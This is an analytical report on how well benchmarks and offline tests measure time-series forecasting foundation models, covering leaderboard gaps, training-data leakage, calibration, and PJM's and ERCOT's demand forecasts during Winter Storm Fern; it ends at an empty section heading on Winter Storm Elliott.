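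*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) reports that GIFT-Eval listed 128 entries on 7 September 2026. The top ten were all agentic pipelines, systems that select or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine declared no code that others could use to reproduce them. *t0* (2026), a paper on a competing model, reports that Google's TimesFM-3 led the released zero-shot models with a CRPS of 0.4557.

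TimesFM-3 also ranked first among the 29 methods compared on fev-bench in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September. Two variants of Chronos-2 came next. TabPFN-3.5, a general-purpose model for tables with no special training on time series, came sixth. By November, fev-bench had 40 entries.

### Gaps too small to measure

Sikder and Pillutla calculated how large the true difference between two models must be for a leaderboard to detect it four times out of five. Although GIFT-Eval has 97 configurations, they count only 28 independent datasets, because a model that does well on a dataset at one horizon tends to do well on it at others. With 28 datasets, two neighbouring models would have to differ by 6.8 places in average rank for the difference to be detected that often. Typical neighbours in the top ten are 0.91 places apart, and the whole top ten spans 11 places. Telling typical neighbours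 apart would take about 48 times as many datasets.

A statistical test couldn't separate any of the nine neighbouring pairs of models in fev-bench's top ten. Chronos-2 did have a statistically clear lead in Shchur and colleagues' earlier comparison of 21 models, nearly five points of skill ahead of the next model, but the number of competitors has since grown. Adding more series doesn't automatically make models easier to separate. BOOM, a benchmark built from computer-monitoring data, can separate all nine neighbouring pairs if each of its 2,554 series counts as independent evidence, but only five if series from the same domain count as one source.

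When gaps are this small and models are ordered by average rank, a new entry can reverse the order of two existing models that nobody has rerun, because it pushes them down by different amounts on different datasets. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the history of four leaderboards and found 43 such reversals within the top ten, in 31 of 226 updates. The geometric mean avoids this because each model's score depends only on its own errors and the baseline's. When GIFT-Eval is ranked by geometric mean, 17 entries, including TimesFM-3, can't be distinguished from the leader on the benchmark's data. Practitioners therefore have no firm evidence that a pipeline nobody else can rebuild is more accurate than a model they can download.

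### Leakage from training data

A zero-shot score means little if the model was trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 foundation models. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any model. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used for zero-shot tests of Chronos and TimesFM. Checking for such overlaps by name doesn't work well, since "Electricity" in one collection is "ECL" in another, and "Elecdemand" is part of the Australian data with its values divided by 1,000.

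The size of the leakage effect is less certain. Aksu and colleagues compared two versions of the foundation model Moirai, one of which had been trained on about 0.1% of the test data. Meyer and colleagues calculated that, on the leaked datasets, this version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The largest model benefited most. However, the rest of the two versions' training data also differed, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The table behind these averages also lists the same twelve values for two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

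A model can also learn about a test period from other series that cover the same dates, which Meyer and colleagues call indirect leakage. They cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without having trained on it. The average error was 439 when the training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when those data also covered the test period. Nobody could achieve the second result in practice, because someone forecasting next month's metro ridership doesn't yet have next month's bus figures.

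Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect would persist in a more mixed collection. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices and none of them the S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. When the index data used for training ended in December 2019, the average error up to 1 May 2020 was 217 points. When the data ran through December 2020, the error fell to 190 points. For the rest of the year, both versions had an average error of about 108 points.

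The extra data helped in eight of ten runs, with gains ranging from 1% to 37%, so Meyer and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call it unambiguous. Still, the experiment shows a problem with backtests. If a bank uses the crash of 2020 to test a model trained in 2025, a good forecast may reflect what the model learned from other markets during the same crash.

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data and having benchmarks guarantee that the test data are separate from the training data. The test series would have to be new, with every observation coming after the last training date of every model compared.

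fev-bench relies on disclosure instead. Developers declare which tasks overlap with their training data, and the benchmark replaces their model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. Moirai 2.0 had declared overlaps on 28% of the tasks. Shchur and colleagues also tried leaving out Moirai 2.0 and dropping the ten tasks on which any other model had an overlap, and the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same. But a declaration covers only the same dataset at the same frequency, so it can't catch indirect leakage. Meyer and colleagues would count even a version of the same data at another frequency.

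*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulates new test series from known equations, so no model can have seen or memorised them. However, skill on simulated data may not carry over to real demand or prices.

### Tests on data from after training

Researchers can test on real data without leakage if they wait for new observations. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon intensity in Nordic electricity zones, distinguishes two ways to do this. In a post-release holdout, every test hour comes after the models' release, but researchers make the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In a live test, they issue the forecasts while most of the test hours are still in the future. Both methods keep the test outcomes out of the models' training data, but a live test also stops researchers from adjusting settings after seeing the outcomes.

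*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that Meyer and several of the same colleagues built to collect live forecasts of 186 energy series from Europe and the United States. The platform accepts forecasts only until the next measurement arrives, and it archives the data available at that moment because grid data are often corrected later.

The published results for 2025 come from backtests in which each model entered only after its release. They use Elo ratings, which measure how models perform against one another. Chronos-2 scored 1289, TiRex 1270 and Moirai 2.0 1263, but the margins of error are roughly 70 to 100 points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. The seasonal naive forecast scored only 922, so leakage can't be the sole reason that foundation models beat simple baselines.

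That is a weak test, because the models were otherwise compared only with simple methods such as moving averages, whereas grid operators use models fitted to their own data and weather. TS-Arena also leaves out generation from hard coal and natural gas, because those series stay at zero for long periods and then spike with weather and demand, though those spikes may be what an operator most needs to forecast.

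*Impermanent* (2026) runs a live benchmark on software-development activity, but it contains no energy data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields. Over one month of live forecasts on ten datasets, Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 had the best CRPS ranks among the eight foundation models compared. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 came last, even though they score well on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how well the models handle changing data.

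Their other results make that explanation doubtful. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on squared error but a worse average rank than ARIMA on CRPS. In four weekly snapshots, the CRPS lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, two of which had come last over the month. Rankings may be that unstable, but a mistake in how the platform handled some models' quantiles could produce the same pattern, and a month of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

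### Different series, horizons and settings

Even without leakage, the choice of test series can determine which model ranks first. Roque and others, cited by Meyer and colleagues, found that they could make 46% of the models they tested look like the best by choosing only four favourable datasets.

A model's ranking can also depend on how far ahead it forecasts. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts time series into eight groups by their structure. TimesFM-3 came first in at least five of the eight groups in every set of tests, so a few unusual datasets don't explain its lead. But in one group, its error was 3% lower than Chronos-2's at short horizons and 17% higher at medium ones.

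Leaderboards don't record how much history each model received. Sikder and Pillutla reran four models with 512 past steps, about three weeks of hourly data, instead of the longer histories in their documentation. Errors rose by 15.3% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto 1.0 and by 6.2% for Moirai 2.0, while the effect on Chronos-Bolt was unclear. For comparison, the top ten of GIFT-Eval spans 11.8%. A utility with a newly installed meter could therefore get much worse forecasts than the leaderboard suggests.

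Researchers still disagree about whether elaborate networks help at all when models are trained separately for each dataset. Much of the debate rests on a few standard datasets of weather, electricity, traffic and exchange rates, with forecasts of up to 720 steps ahead. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues reported that DLinear, a model with a single linear layer, matched or beat many transformers on such datasets. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) cut a well-known transformer, PatchTST, down to one layer and found its errors on eight datasets broadly comparable to those published for deeper versions. Yıldırım ran each configuration with only one random seed, so small differences mean little. But if one layer does about as well as several, a narrow win on these datasets is weak evidence for a more complex design.

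Shchur and colleagues accept that general benchmarks can miss how a model performs in a particular field, but argue that their overall ranking is fairly robust because it barely changes when every field, or every sampling frequency, gets equal weight. They also defend fixed test data as a tool for development, because researchers can't see which series a model gets wrong in competitions with hidden test data, and may wait months for outcomes in live tests. The wait is a weaker objection for electricity, where TS-Arena can score a forecast within one to three days, although covering every season still takes a year.

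### A storm inside an average

Suppose a utility compares two demand models over a year of 8,760 hours, including 100 hours of severe storms. Model A errs by 2% in each of the 8,660 ordinary hours and by 10% in each storm hour. Model B errs by 2.2% in every hour. Model A's average error is

(8,660 · 2% + 100 · 10%) / 8,760 = 2.09%,

so it wins the benchmark, even though its errors in the storms are more than four times as large as Model B's. For the storms, Model B is the safer choice.

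Model B can also be the better choice for the whole year. Its error is 0.2 points higher than Model A's in each ordinary hour, or 1,732 points in total, and 7.8 points lower in each storm hour, or 780 in total. If a point of error costs more than 2.22 times as much during a storm as at other times, Model B is cheaper overall. Model B also does better when the errors are squared before averaging, with a root mean squared error of 2.20% against 2.26%. But a test that covers only the last 10% of the year, about five weeks, may contain no storm. Model A would then win by 2% to 2.2%, and the score would not show its large errors during storms.

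A utility can use a benchmark to shortlist models, because a large, repeated gap between scores is good evidence of relative skill on series like those in the test. But the scores don't show how large a model's errors will be at the utility's own substations or what they will cost. A good average score also doesn't establish that a model's probabilities are well calibrated, which takes separate tests on data from the relevant sector. To choose between Models A and B, the utility would have to score the storm hours separately and weight the errors by its own costs.

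## Controlled tests on electricity, financial and patient data

Researchers can check calibration separately from accuracy by running forecasters on a sector's past data and comparing the stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happened. Nobody acts on the forecasts in these offline tests. The researchers choose the data, the inputs and the competing models, so they can often work out why a model failed.

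### Calibration on its own

A good CRPS doesn't establish good calibration, because the score also rewards narrow and accurate forecasts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a measure of calibration alone. For each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, they calculated how far the share of outcomes below the forecast quantile was from the stated level. If 14% of outcomes fall below a quantile labelled 10%, the distance is 0.04. The calibration error is the average of the nine distances, and Adler and colleagues regard values below 0.05 as good.

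The study tested five foundation models zero-shot: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. The baselines were ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The six datasets contained online reviews, shop sales, crime reports, patent filings, glucose readings and heart rates, and each forecast covered 64 steps. On every dataset except patents, the foundation models' calibration errors were between 0.012 and 0.077, and the baselines' were between 0.061 and 0.204. On patents, every model did badly, with errors from 0.154 to 0.259.

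These forecasters were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, whereas image classifiers and language models tend to be overconfident. Excluding patents, the share of outcomes that fell within the forecasters' intervals was at most 6 percentage points above the stated share and at most 10.5 points below it, averaged over four interval widths. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train the forecasters on the pinball loss.

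The comparison with ARIMA is weaker than it looks because the study seems to have miscalculated ARIMA's intervals. Adler and colleagues also tested the models on pure random noise, which ARIMA should forecast almost perfectly, but its intervals were 2.03 times as wide as they should have been. For normally distributed noise, doubling the width of correct 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals raises their average coverage by about 25 points, close to the 24 points by which ARIMA's coverage was too high. The foundation models' low errors don't depend on that comparison, and neither does their advantage over N-BEATS, although N-BEATS had only about 700 time steps per series to learn from.

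### Overconfidence in long forecasts

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas reported less encouraging results in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested six foundation models on second-by-second vehicle counts at a Romanian junction, hourly electricity load in Poland and daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated when forecasting traffic ten seconds ahead. But when they forecast the next 30 minutes, the intervals meant to contain 80% of the counts contained about 7% for TimesFM and 24% for Moirai 2.0. The coverage error of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed below 6 percentage points at every horizon.

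The exact traffic percentages mean little, because a recording of about two hours fits only two test windows of that length. The Polish data allow 17 windows at the longest horizon, four weeks. Moirai 2.0's point forecasts were good at that horizon, with an average error of 6.6% against 6.4% for Chronos-2. But the average distance by which actual load fell outside Moirai 2.0's intervals was more than four times as large as at 12 hours.

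The two studies disagree mostly because they looked at different horizons. All five foundation models in Adler and colleagues' study could forecast 64 steps without taking their own forecasts as input, but many models have to do so for longer forecasts. Suppose demand at hour 64 could plausibly be 2,000 MW above or below the median forecast. If the program feeds back only the median, the model's input doesn't reflect that uncertainty, and its forecast interval for hour 65 can be as narrow as the one for hour 1.

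When Adler and colleagues extended forecasts to 256 steps, every model that had to feed its own forecasts back in as input became overconfident, especially when each pass covered fewer steps. They compared two ways of carrying the uncertainty forward. Moirai 2.0's method runs the model separately on a continuation for each quantile and then merges the results. The other draws 100 random trajectories, feeds each one back separately and calculates the quantiles at the end. The trajectories gave better calibration but needed more computation. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need feedback at this length, also tended to be better calibrated.

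Toto was an exception in the Cypriot results, with coverage only 7 points off at 1,800 seconds. Michael and colleagues credit its output distribution, which allows for extreme values. But when Adler and colleagues attached different output layers to the same models, a similar heavy-tailed distribution was no better calibrated than plain quantiles. Toto also forecasts by sampling trajectories, which seems the more likely reason.

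Michael and colleagues' results provide less evidence about networks trained for one task. PatchTST did very badly, with large coverage errors on all three datasets, but they had cut it down to one layer and trained it only on the history and the single stretch just before each test window.

### Electricity demand in Texas

*Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) tested four foundation models on ERCOT's hourly demand from 2020 to 2024. It compared them with a forecast that repeats the previous week, a seasonal version of ARIMA, and Prophet, a model that adds a trend and seasonal curves. None of the models received weather data.

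With 2,048 hours of history (about twelve weeks), the best three foundation models had a MASE between 0.31 and 0.33 for next-day forecasts. Seasonal ARIMA, an established statistical method, reached 0.37, so the foundation models' lead over it was modest. Prophet reached 0.61, and repeating the previous week reached 0.75. Simeone's test found no significant difference among the top three, and some of his figures differ between his text and his tables.

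The advantage was larger with little history. With 24 hours of data, Chronos-Bolt had a MASE of 0.55, while Prophet's exceeded 74 because it fitted more than 20 parameters to 24 values. A utility with a new substation could therefore use Chronos-Bolt almost immediately. Still, a forecast that repeated the previous week scored 0.59, better than Chronos-2's 0.66, though it needs a week of data.

For 90% intervals, coverage was 95.1% for Chronos-2, 86.1% for Chronos-Bolt, 71.0% for Moirai 2.0 and 69.7% for Prophet. Moirai 2.0's result seems to contradict Adler and colleagues, since a 24-hour forecast needs no feedback. But Simeone drew samples from its quantiles and left out the lowest and highest 5% of the distribution. If he then took the middle 90% of those samples, he was testing an 81% interval. That would account for nine of the 19 percentage points by which coverage fell short of 90%,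 leaving a real shortfall of about ten.

He also compared errors across periods when demand behaved differently. The figures below are MASE for the next day, using 512 hours of history.

| Model | Normal summer | COVID-19 lockdown | Winter Storm Uri | Holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
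| Prophet | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The lockdown lowered demand by 15% to 20% and changed its daily pattern, yet the three foundation models in the table did slightly better than in a normal summer. Simeone suggests this was because demand had become more regular. The models did about as badly on holidays as during Uri, the storm of February 2021 that led to widespread power cuts. An operator can largely prevent the holiday errors, because the dates are known in advance and a model such as Chronos-2 accepts them as an input.

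Simeone recommends Moirai 2.0 for robustness because its error rose by the smallest percentage during Winter Storm Uri, 128% against 168% for Chronos-2. But Moirai 2.0 started from a larger error, which makes the percentage smaller. The two models' errors during the storm were almost equal.

### Peaks on 200 German feeders

Electricity load is harder to forecast closer to the customer, where one household's car charger can be a noticeable part of the total. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the load on 200 low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply individual streets, which each served an average of 36 homes and two or three businesses. The forecasts covered four days in 384 steps of 15 minutes. The researchers published the data after the foundation models were released, so the models could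 not have been trained on it.

Chronos-2 had the lowest average error on the median feeder, 3.84 kilowatts (kW). The best model trained on local data, a set of boosted decision trees called XGBoost+, had an error of 4.18 kW. Averaging the same weekday over the previous four weeks gave an error of 5.32 kW. Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 89.8% of outcomes, compared with 80.9% for XGBoost+. Kaas and colleagues caution that more sophisticated local models would probably narrow the gap.

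Chronos-Bolt's 90% intervals contained only about 62% of outcomes, compared with 86% in Texas. The two tests differ in both their data and the number of steps forecast. Chronos-Bolt forecasts 64 steps per pass and then feeds a single central forecast back in as input, so it needs one pass for a day of hourly demand and six for these feeders. Its quantiles also stop at 0.1 and 0.9, so a 90% interval is wider than any its developers trained it to produce.

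An operator mostly needs to know whether a feeder will be overloaded. Real overloads were too rare to score, so Kaas and colleagues counted a peak whenever the hourly average exceeded 40% of that feeder's maximum. By this definition, consumption peaks occurred in about 16% of quarter-hours. Chronos-2's central forecast identified 72% of them, only six points more than the average of the last four weeks, although its average error was 28% lower.

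Using the forecast's 95th percentile instead catches more peaks but causes more false warnings. The counts below are approximate quarter-hours per feeder per year, calculated from the study's average rates. The last column gives the costs at which each of the four rules is cheapest.

| Forecast used for warnings | Missed peaks | False warnings | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, central forecast | 1,560 | 1,060 | up to 3 times a false warning |
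| Chronos-Bolt, 95th percentile | 540 | 4,220 | 3 to 9 times |
| XGBoost+, 95th percentile | 235 | 6,840 | 9 to 14 times |
| Chronos-2, 95th percentile | 105 | 8,620 | more than 14 times |

In this comparison, the most accurate and best-calibrated model doesn't always cost an operator the least. Chronos-Bolt does well in the second row because its estimate of the 95th percentile is too low, which happens to suit an operator whose misses cost three to nine times as much as false warnings. Kaas and colleagues didn't test a lower quantile from Chronos-2, which might suit such an operator even better. They rank the rules by a score that combines the share of peaks found with the share of warnings that were right. Chronos-Bolt's 95th percentile scores higher than Chronos-2's, 0.67 to 0.55, but the score doesn't include what an operator's errors cost.

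### Forecasts inside an energy controller

Binder, Schreck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, used forecasts of electricity demand and solar output to run a simulated battery and measured the operating costs. The battery's controller plans charging and discharging over the coming hours, carries out the first step and then plans again with newer data. More accurate forecasts didn't reliably lower costs. Forecasts taken from high quantiles had larger statistical errors but reduced operating costs.

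The reason was the electricity tariff, which charged for peak demand, the highest power a customer draws during the billing period. Underestimating one peak can leave the battery empty when it is needed and raise the whole bill. Overestimating it usually just leaves some stored energy unused for a while. Binder and colleagues call the result counterintuitive, but it follows from the rule that a forecast should aim for a higher quantile when underestimates cost more than overestimates.

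They conclude that foundation models are valuable mainly for their estimates of uncertainty. Their result supports using probabilistic forecasts, but gradient-boosted trees and ordinary neural networks can also produce high quantiles, so the benefit may come from choosing a suitable quantile, regardless of which family of model produces it.

Simeone also used forecasts to set power reserves, with less convincing results. He calculated that basing reserves on Chronos-Bolt's forecasts, instead of always holding 10% extra, would cut reserves by 63.8% and still be sufficient 99.9% of the time. The calculation covered one summer peak period and used the forecast's 99.9th percentile. Chronos-Bolt's highest quantile is the 90th percentile, so he estimated the 99.9th by fitting a normal curve, on which it is 2.4 times as far from the centre as the 90th. Checking that shortages occur only once in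 a thousand hours would take years of data, and the same model's 90% intervals had already missed more outcomes than they should.

A simulated battery scheduled with artificial prices lost $19,459 in the period shown because the difference between charging and discharging prices was too small to cover the cost of battery wear. Better forecasts wouldn't have made that period profitable.

### Stock returns

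Electricity demand repeats every day and every week, but stock returns have almost no such pattern. For the S&P 500 fund, Michael and colleagues predicted the next day's price as today's price plus a small average change, and this method had an average error of 0.79%. TiRex's error was 0.80% and Chronos-2's was 0.82%.

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* reports a much larger test, with about 18 million forecasts of next-day returns on US stocks from 2001 to 2023. Its main measure of accuracy, R², compares a model's squared errors with those from forecasting a return of zero for every stock, so a negative value means that the model did worse than the zero forecast. With five days of history, Chronos scored −46.9% zero-shot and −17.0% after further training on financial data. With 512 days, it scored −1.4% zero-shot and −1.9% after further training. CatBoost, an ensemble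 of decision trees trained on returns, scored between −0.25% and −0.03%.

A forecast with a poor R² can still help an investor, who might only need to know which stocks will do better than others. Suppose one stock will gain 0.1% and another will lose 0.1%. Forecasts of +1% and −1% have an R² of −8,000%, but they identify which stock to buy. The study therefore tested a portfolio that each day bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the 10% with the lowest. It measured the result by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, both converted to annual figures.

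With 512 days of history, CatBoost's portfolio returned 47.0% a year before trading costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.39, even though its R² was slightly below zero. Chronos, used zero-shot, returned 20.2% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.92. Further training on financial data reduced Chronos's returns to almost nothing. With 252 days of history, that training made its forecasts more accurate, raising R² from −2.5% to −1.85%, but eliminated the zero-shot model's positive returns.

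Training from scratch worked better. The researchers trained a small version of Chronos from scratch for each year, using only financial data from earlier years, and its portfolio returned 36.8% with a Sharpe ratio of 5.42. A small TimesFM model reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, higher than CatBoost's, after training on returns from 94 countries and regions and on company characteristics such as profitability. Replacing the company data with artificial series brought similar gains, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come only from the financial information in the company data.

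The zero-shot and further-trained versions of Chronos were much larger than the one trained from scratch, so the models differed in more than their training. The further training also used the developers' recommended settings, which may not suit stock returns. But the public models' training data may include some of the test years, which should have helped them, so their weak results are harder to excuse. A few newer foundation models did much better zero-shot when given long histories, and one came close to CatBoost, but none did so consistently.

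Trading costs would reduce all of these portfolio returns. The strategy trades every day, and a gross return of 47% a year is less than 0.2% per trading day. When the study assumed costs of 0.2%, only some portfolios kept a positive Sharpe ratio. At 0.4%, every portfolio in its cost tables lost money. The results are better evidence of how well the models rank stocks than of what an investor could have earned.

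### Glucose and heart rate

Two of Adler and colleagues' datasets contain measurements of people's bodies. In one, sixteen people wore glucose sensors for about ten days, with a reading every five minutes, and the models forecast the next 64 readings, a little over five hours. The foundation models' calibration errors were between 0.031 and 0.050, which counts as good. But their average error was about six times the typical change from one reading to the next, and ARIMA was about as accurate.

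Most of the foundation models' intervals were also nearly as wide as the overall spread of the readings. A forecaster that always gave a person's usual glucose range could be well calibrated too, but it couldn't predict an unusual drop. Meals and insulin strongly affect glucose over five hours, and the models had no data on either.

The heart-rate data came from six ten-minute recordings of volunteers breathing in time with a metronome. The foundation models forecast 64 seconds ahead with scaled errors between 1.10 and 1.26, compared with 1.12 for ARIMA. Their intervals were narrower relative to the spread of the data than those for glucose, but somewhat less well calibrated, with calibration errors from 0.048 to 0.077.

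These results show that forecasters can stay well calibrated on series unlike most of their training data, even when they offer little benefit in accuracy. The results are weak evidence about hospital patients, whose condition can change because of bleeding, infection or a new drug. Adler and colleagues tested no quantile below 0.1 or above 0.9, and a dangerous glucose level or heart rate may lie well outside that range. They cite Gu and others, who found that strong results on common forecasting datasets don't necessarily carry over to patients' vital signs.

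### Conditions missing from offline tests

Offline tests often give models better inputs than they would have in use. In the German study, the models received weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead for all four days of the prediction period. When Kaas and colleagues removed the weather and calendar inputs, Chronos-2's average error rose by 25%, to 4.81 kW, and the share of solar export peaks it identified fell from 77% to 61%. An operator using real four-day weather forecasts would probably get results between those with and without these inputs.

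Data can also arrive late. Simeone deleted up to 20% of the hours in each history at random and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the remaining values. Prophet's error rose by only 2%, and Chronos-Bolt's didn't change to three decimal places, which is surprising because its input had changed. Random gaps are an easy test because neighbouring hours give a good idea of the missing values. When a meter loses its connection, the missing hours are consecutive and often the most recent, in which case there is no later value to draw a line to.

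People's reactions to a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a forecast warns that a feeder will be overloaded at 7 p.m., and the operator slows down car charging to prevent it. The load stays within the limit, so the warning looks false when the forecast is later compared with the actual load, even though it was useful. Offline tests avoid this problem by using periods when nobody had the forecast, but that also means they can't measure how well operators would respond to it.

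Intervention also complicates the one extreme event in these tests. During Uri, demand for heating rose steeply, and then ERCOT cut off customers to protect the grid. ERCOT's data record the electricity it delivered, which was much less than people wanted, so a forecaster that correctly predicted demand that week would have scored badly.

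## How grid operators' forecasts have performed in extreme weather

After a major storm, grid operators usually publish a review that compares their forecasts with what happened. Unlike offline tests, these reviews cover forecasts that people acted on. PJM underestimated demand by about 8% in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 and overestimated it by about 8% in Winter Storm Fern in January 2026.

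### The day-ahead cycle

PJM must publish its demand forecast for the next day by 1 p.m. In the day-ahead market, power plants offer output and buyers bid for the electricity they expect to need. The market then schedules enough supply to meet the bids, which often total less than PJM's forecast. During Winter Storm Fern, bids averaged 5.9% below the forecast, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). PJM fills such gaps by ordering more plants to run, outside the market.

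Grid operators cover errors in the schedule with reserves, which are plants that can raise their output within 10 or 30 minutes and customers who have agreed to cut their use. Operators draw on the same reserves when a plant breaks down and when a demand forecast is too low, so they can usually cope with either problem but may not cope with both at once.

Some plants need orders to run well before 1 p.m. on the previous day. For weekends, PJM has to commit gas-fired plants for several days at once because of how the gas market works. For the period from 10 a.m. on Saturday 24 January to 10 a.m. on Tuesday 27 January, the deadline was 9 a.m. on Friday. Pipeline operators were also requiring customers to take gas at a steady hourly rate, and some plant operators told PJM that their plants would have to run for 72 hours or not at all.

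Cold also forces PJM to make some decisions earlier. *Winter Storm Fern*, Romero Luna's 2026 report for PJM's independent market monitor, cites a 2025 survey in which owners of about 9,000 MW of capacity said their plants couldn't start reliably between 10°F and 20°F. To use such a plant during a cold spell, PJM has to start it before the cold arrives and keep it running. PJM therefore had to commit some plants 95 hours before the peak at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, when its latest forecast was from Thursday.

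### Winter Storm Fern

That Thursday, PJM forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for Tuesday morning, above its winter record of about 144,000 MW from January 2025. Its reasoning was simple. Demand had grown by about 2,000 MW in a year, and the weather forecast was 2°F colder than on the day of the record, which PJM counted as roughly another 2,000 MW. (These are effective temperatures, which allow for wind, averaged over PJM's territory.)

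By Monday evening, four more days of weather data had changed the forecast by only about 100 MW, to 147,242 MW. The actual peak was about 136,400 MW. PJM's *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists the day-ahead error as 7.65%, while the average error for January's daily peaks was 1.87%.

The effective temperature on Tuesday was 6°F higher than Thursday's forecast. At PJM's rate of about 1,000 MW per degree, that accounts for some 6,000 MW of the 10,800 MW error. PJM attributes much of the rest to closed schools and government offices. Schools typically announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., hours after the forecast deadline and shortly before the morning peak. PJM has no common source or format for closure data and no reliable way to convert closures into megawatts.

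Closures may have mattered more than PJM's emphasis on temperature suggests. On Wednesday 28 January, the temperature was about 3°F lower and demand 3,600 MW lower than PJM had expected six days earlier. Temperature can't explain the lower demand, because colder weather raises demand in winter. If each degree of cooling adds 1,000 MW, something else had reduced demand by more than 6,000 MW.

The table gives morning figures in thousands of megawatts. The early forecasts for 29 and 30 January come from a PJM announcement reprinted by PA Environment Daily (2026). The actual peaks are preliminary.

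| Morning | Early forecast (date made) | Day-ahead forecast | Buyers' bids | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 147.3 (22 January) | 147.2 | 137.2 | 136.4 |
| 28 January | 140.2 (22 January) | 144.4 | 133.2 | 136.6 |
| 29 January | 145.3 (27 January) | 141.4 | 135.9 | 139.0 |
| 30 January | 148.0 (27 January) | 141.7 | 132.6 | 138.5 |

For 28 January, the forecast made six days ahead was closer to actual demand than the one made the evening before. The buyers' bids were closer than PJM's day-ahead forecast on two of the four mornings, and their average error was smaller, 2.4% against 4.4%. But they were too low on three mornings, by 3,100 to 5,900 MW. PJM held about 10,000 MW of 30-minute reserves on average during the storm, so if it had scheduled only enough plants to meet the bids, it would have used up much of its reserves before any plant failed.

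In Texas, too, demand was high but lower than forecast, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), because cloud cover kept parts of the state slightly warmer than expected and schools and businesses closed. ERCOT gave no figures for the error. FactSet, a financial data company, found that peak-hour forecasts by PJM, ERCOT and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, were between 5% and 12% above actual demand. FactSet points out that operators have an incentive to forecast high, since a surplus is safer than a shortage. PJM doesn't describe its error as a deliberate margin, though, and the temperatures and closures it cites are consistent with at least most of the gap.

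Enverus, which sells forecasts to energy traders, claims that its day-ahead forecasts of PJM's demand from 26 to 30 January had an error of 1.83%, compared with 3.89% for PJM's own. If an independent check confirmed this, it would be evidence that PJM could have avoided much of its error. But Enverus scored its own model and published the result for five days on which the model had done well, so the figures are weak evidence of which forecast would be better in the next storm.

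### The price of a surplus

When PJM orders a plant to run and the market price doesn't cover the plant's costs, PJM makes up the difference with an uplift payment, which it charges to market participants. Uplift came to $805 million over the ten days from 24 January, or about $27 for every megawatt-hour consumed. On 27 January alone, it was $203 million by PJM's count. Nearly all of it went to gas-fired plants, when gas prices at several trading hubs were above $100 per million British thermal units.

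Forecast error doesn't account for the whole $805 million. Even with a perfect forecast, PJM would have committed some plants early because they might not start in the cold or might not get gas on the day. Romero Luna blames the capacity rules, under which PJM pays plants in advance to be available. A plant can qualify even if it takes 48 hours to start, has to run for at least 96 hours or can't start below 10°F. About 31% of the $805 million went to 51 plants around Chicago and another 34% to ten plants elsewhere. Local grid conditions and individual plants' limits explain this concentration better than an error in forecasting total demand does.

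The early commitments also helped reduce outages caused by fuel problems, which peaked at about 1,600 MW during Fern, compared with 9,500 MW during Elliott. Romero Luna credits PJM's more cautious scheduling since Elliott for the drop. Equipment outages remained much larger, at 18,000 MW.

The forecast of a peak on 27 January, which never came, also seems to have made the days before it harder to manage. To save oil for the peaks it expected, PJM told the owners of about 5,000 MW of oil-fired turbines with little fuel to hold them for emergencies from 25 to 27 January. On 25 January, it had to ask customers in and around Washington, Baltimore and parts of Virginia to cut their use because power lines into the area were at their limits. PJM lists saving fuel as one reason for the heavy flows on those lines, but it doesn't say how much a lower forecast for 27 January would have helped.

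### Winter Storm Elliott

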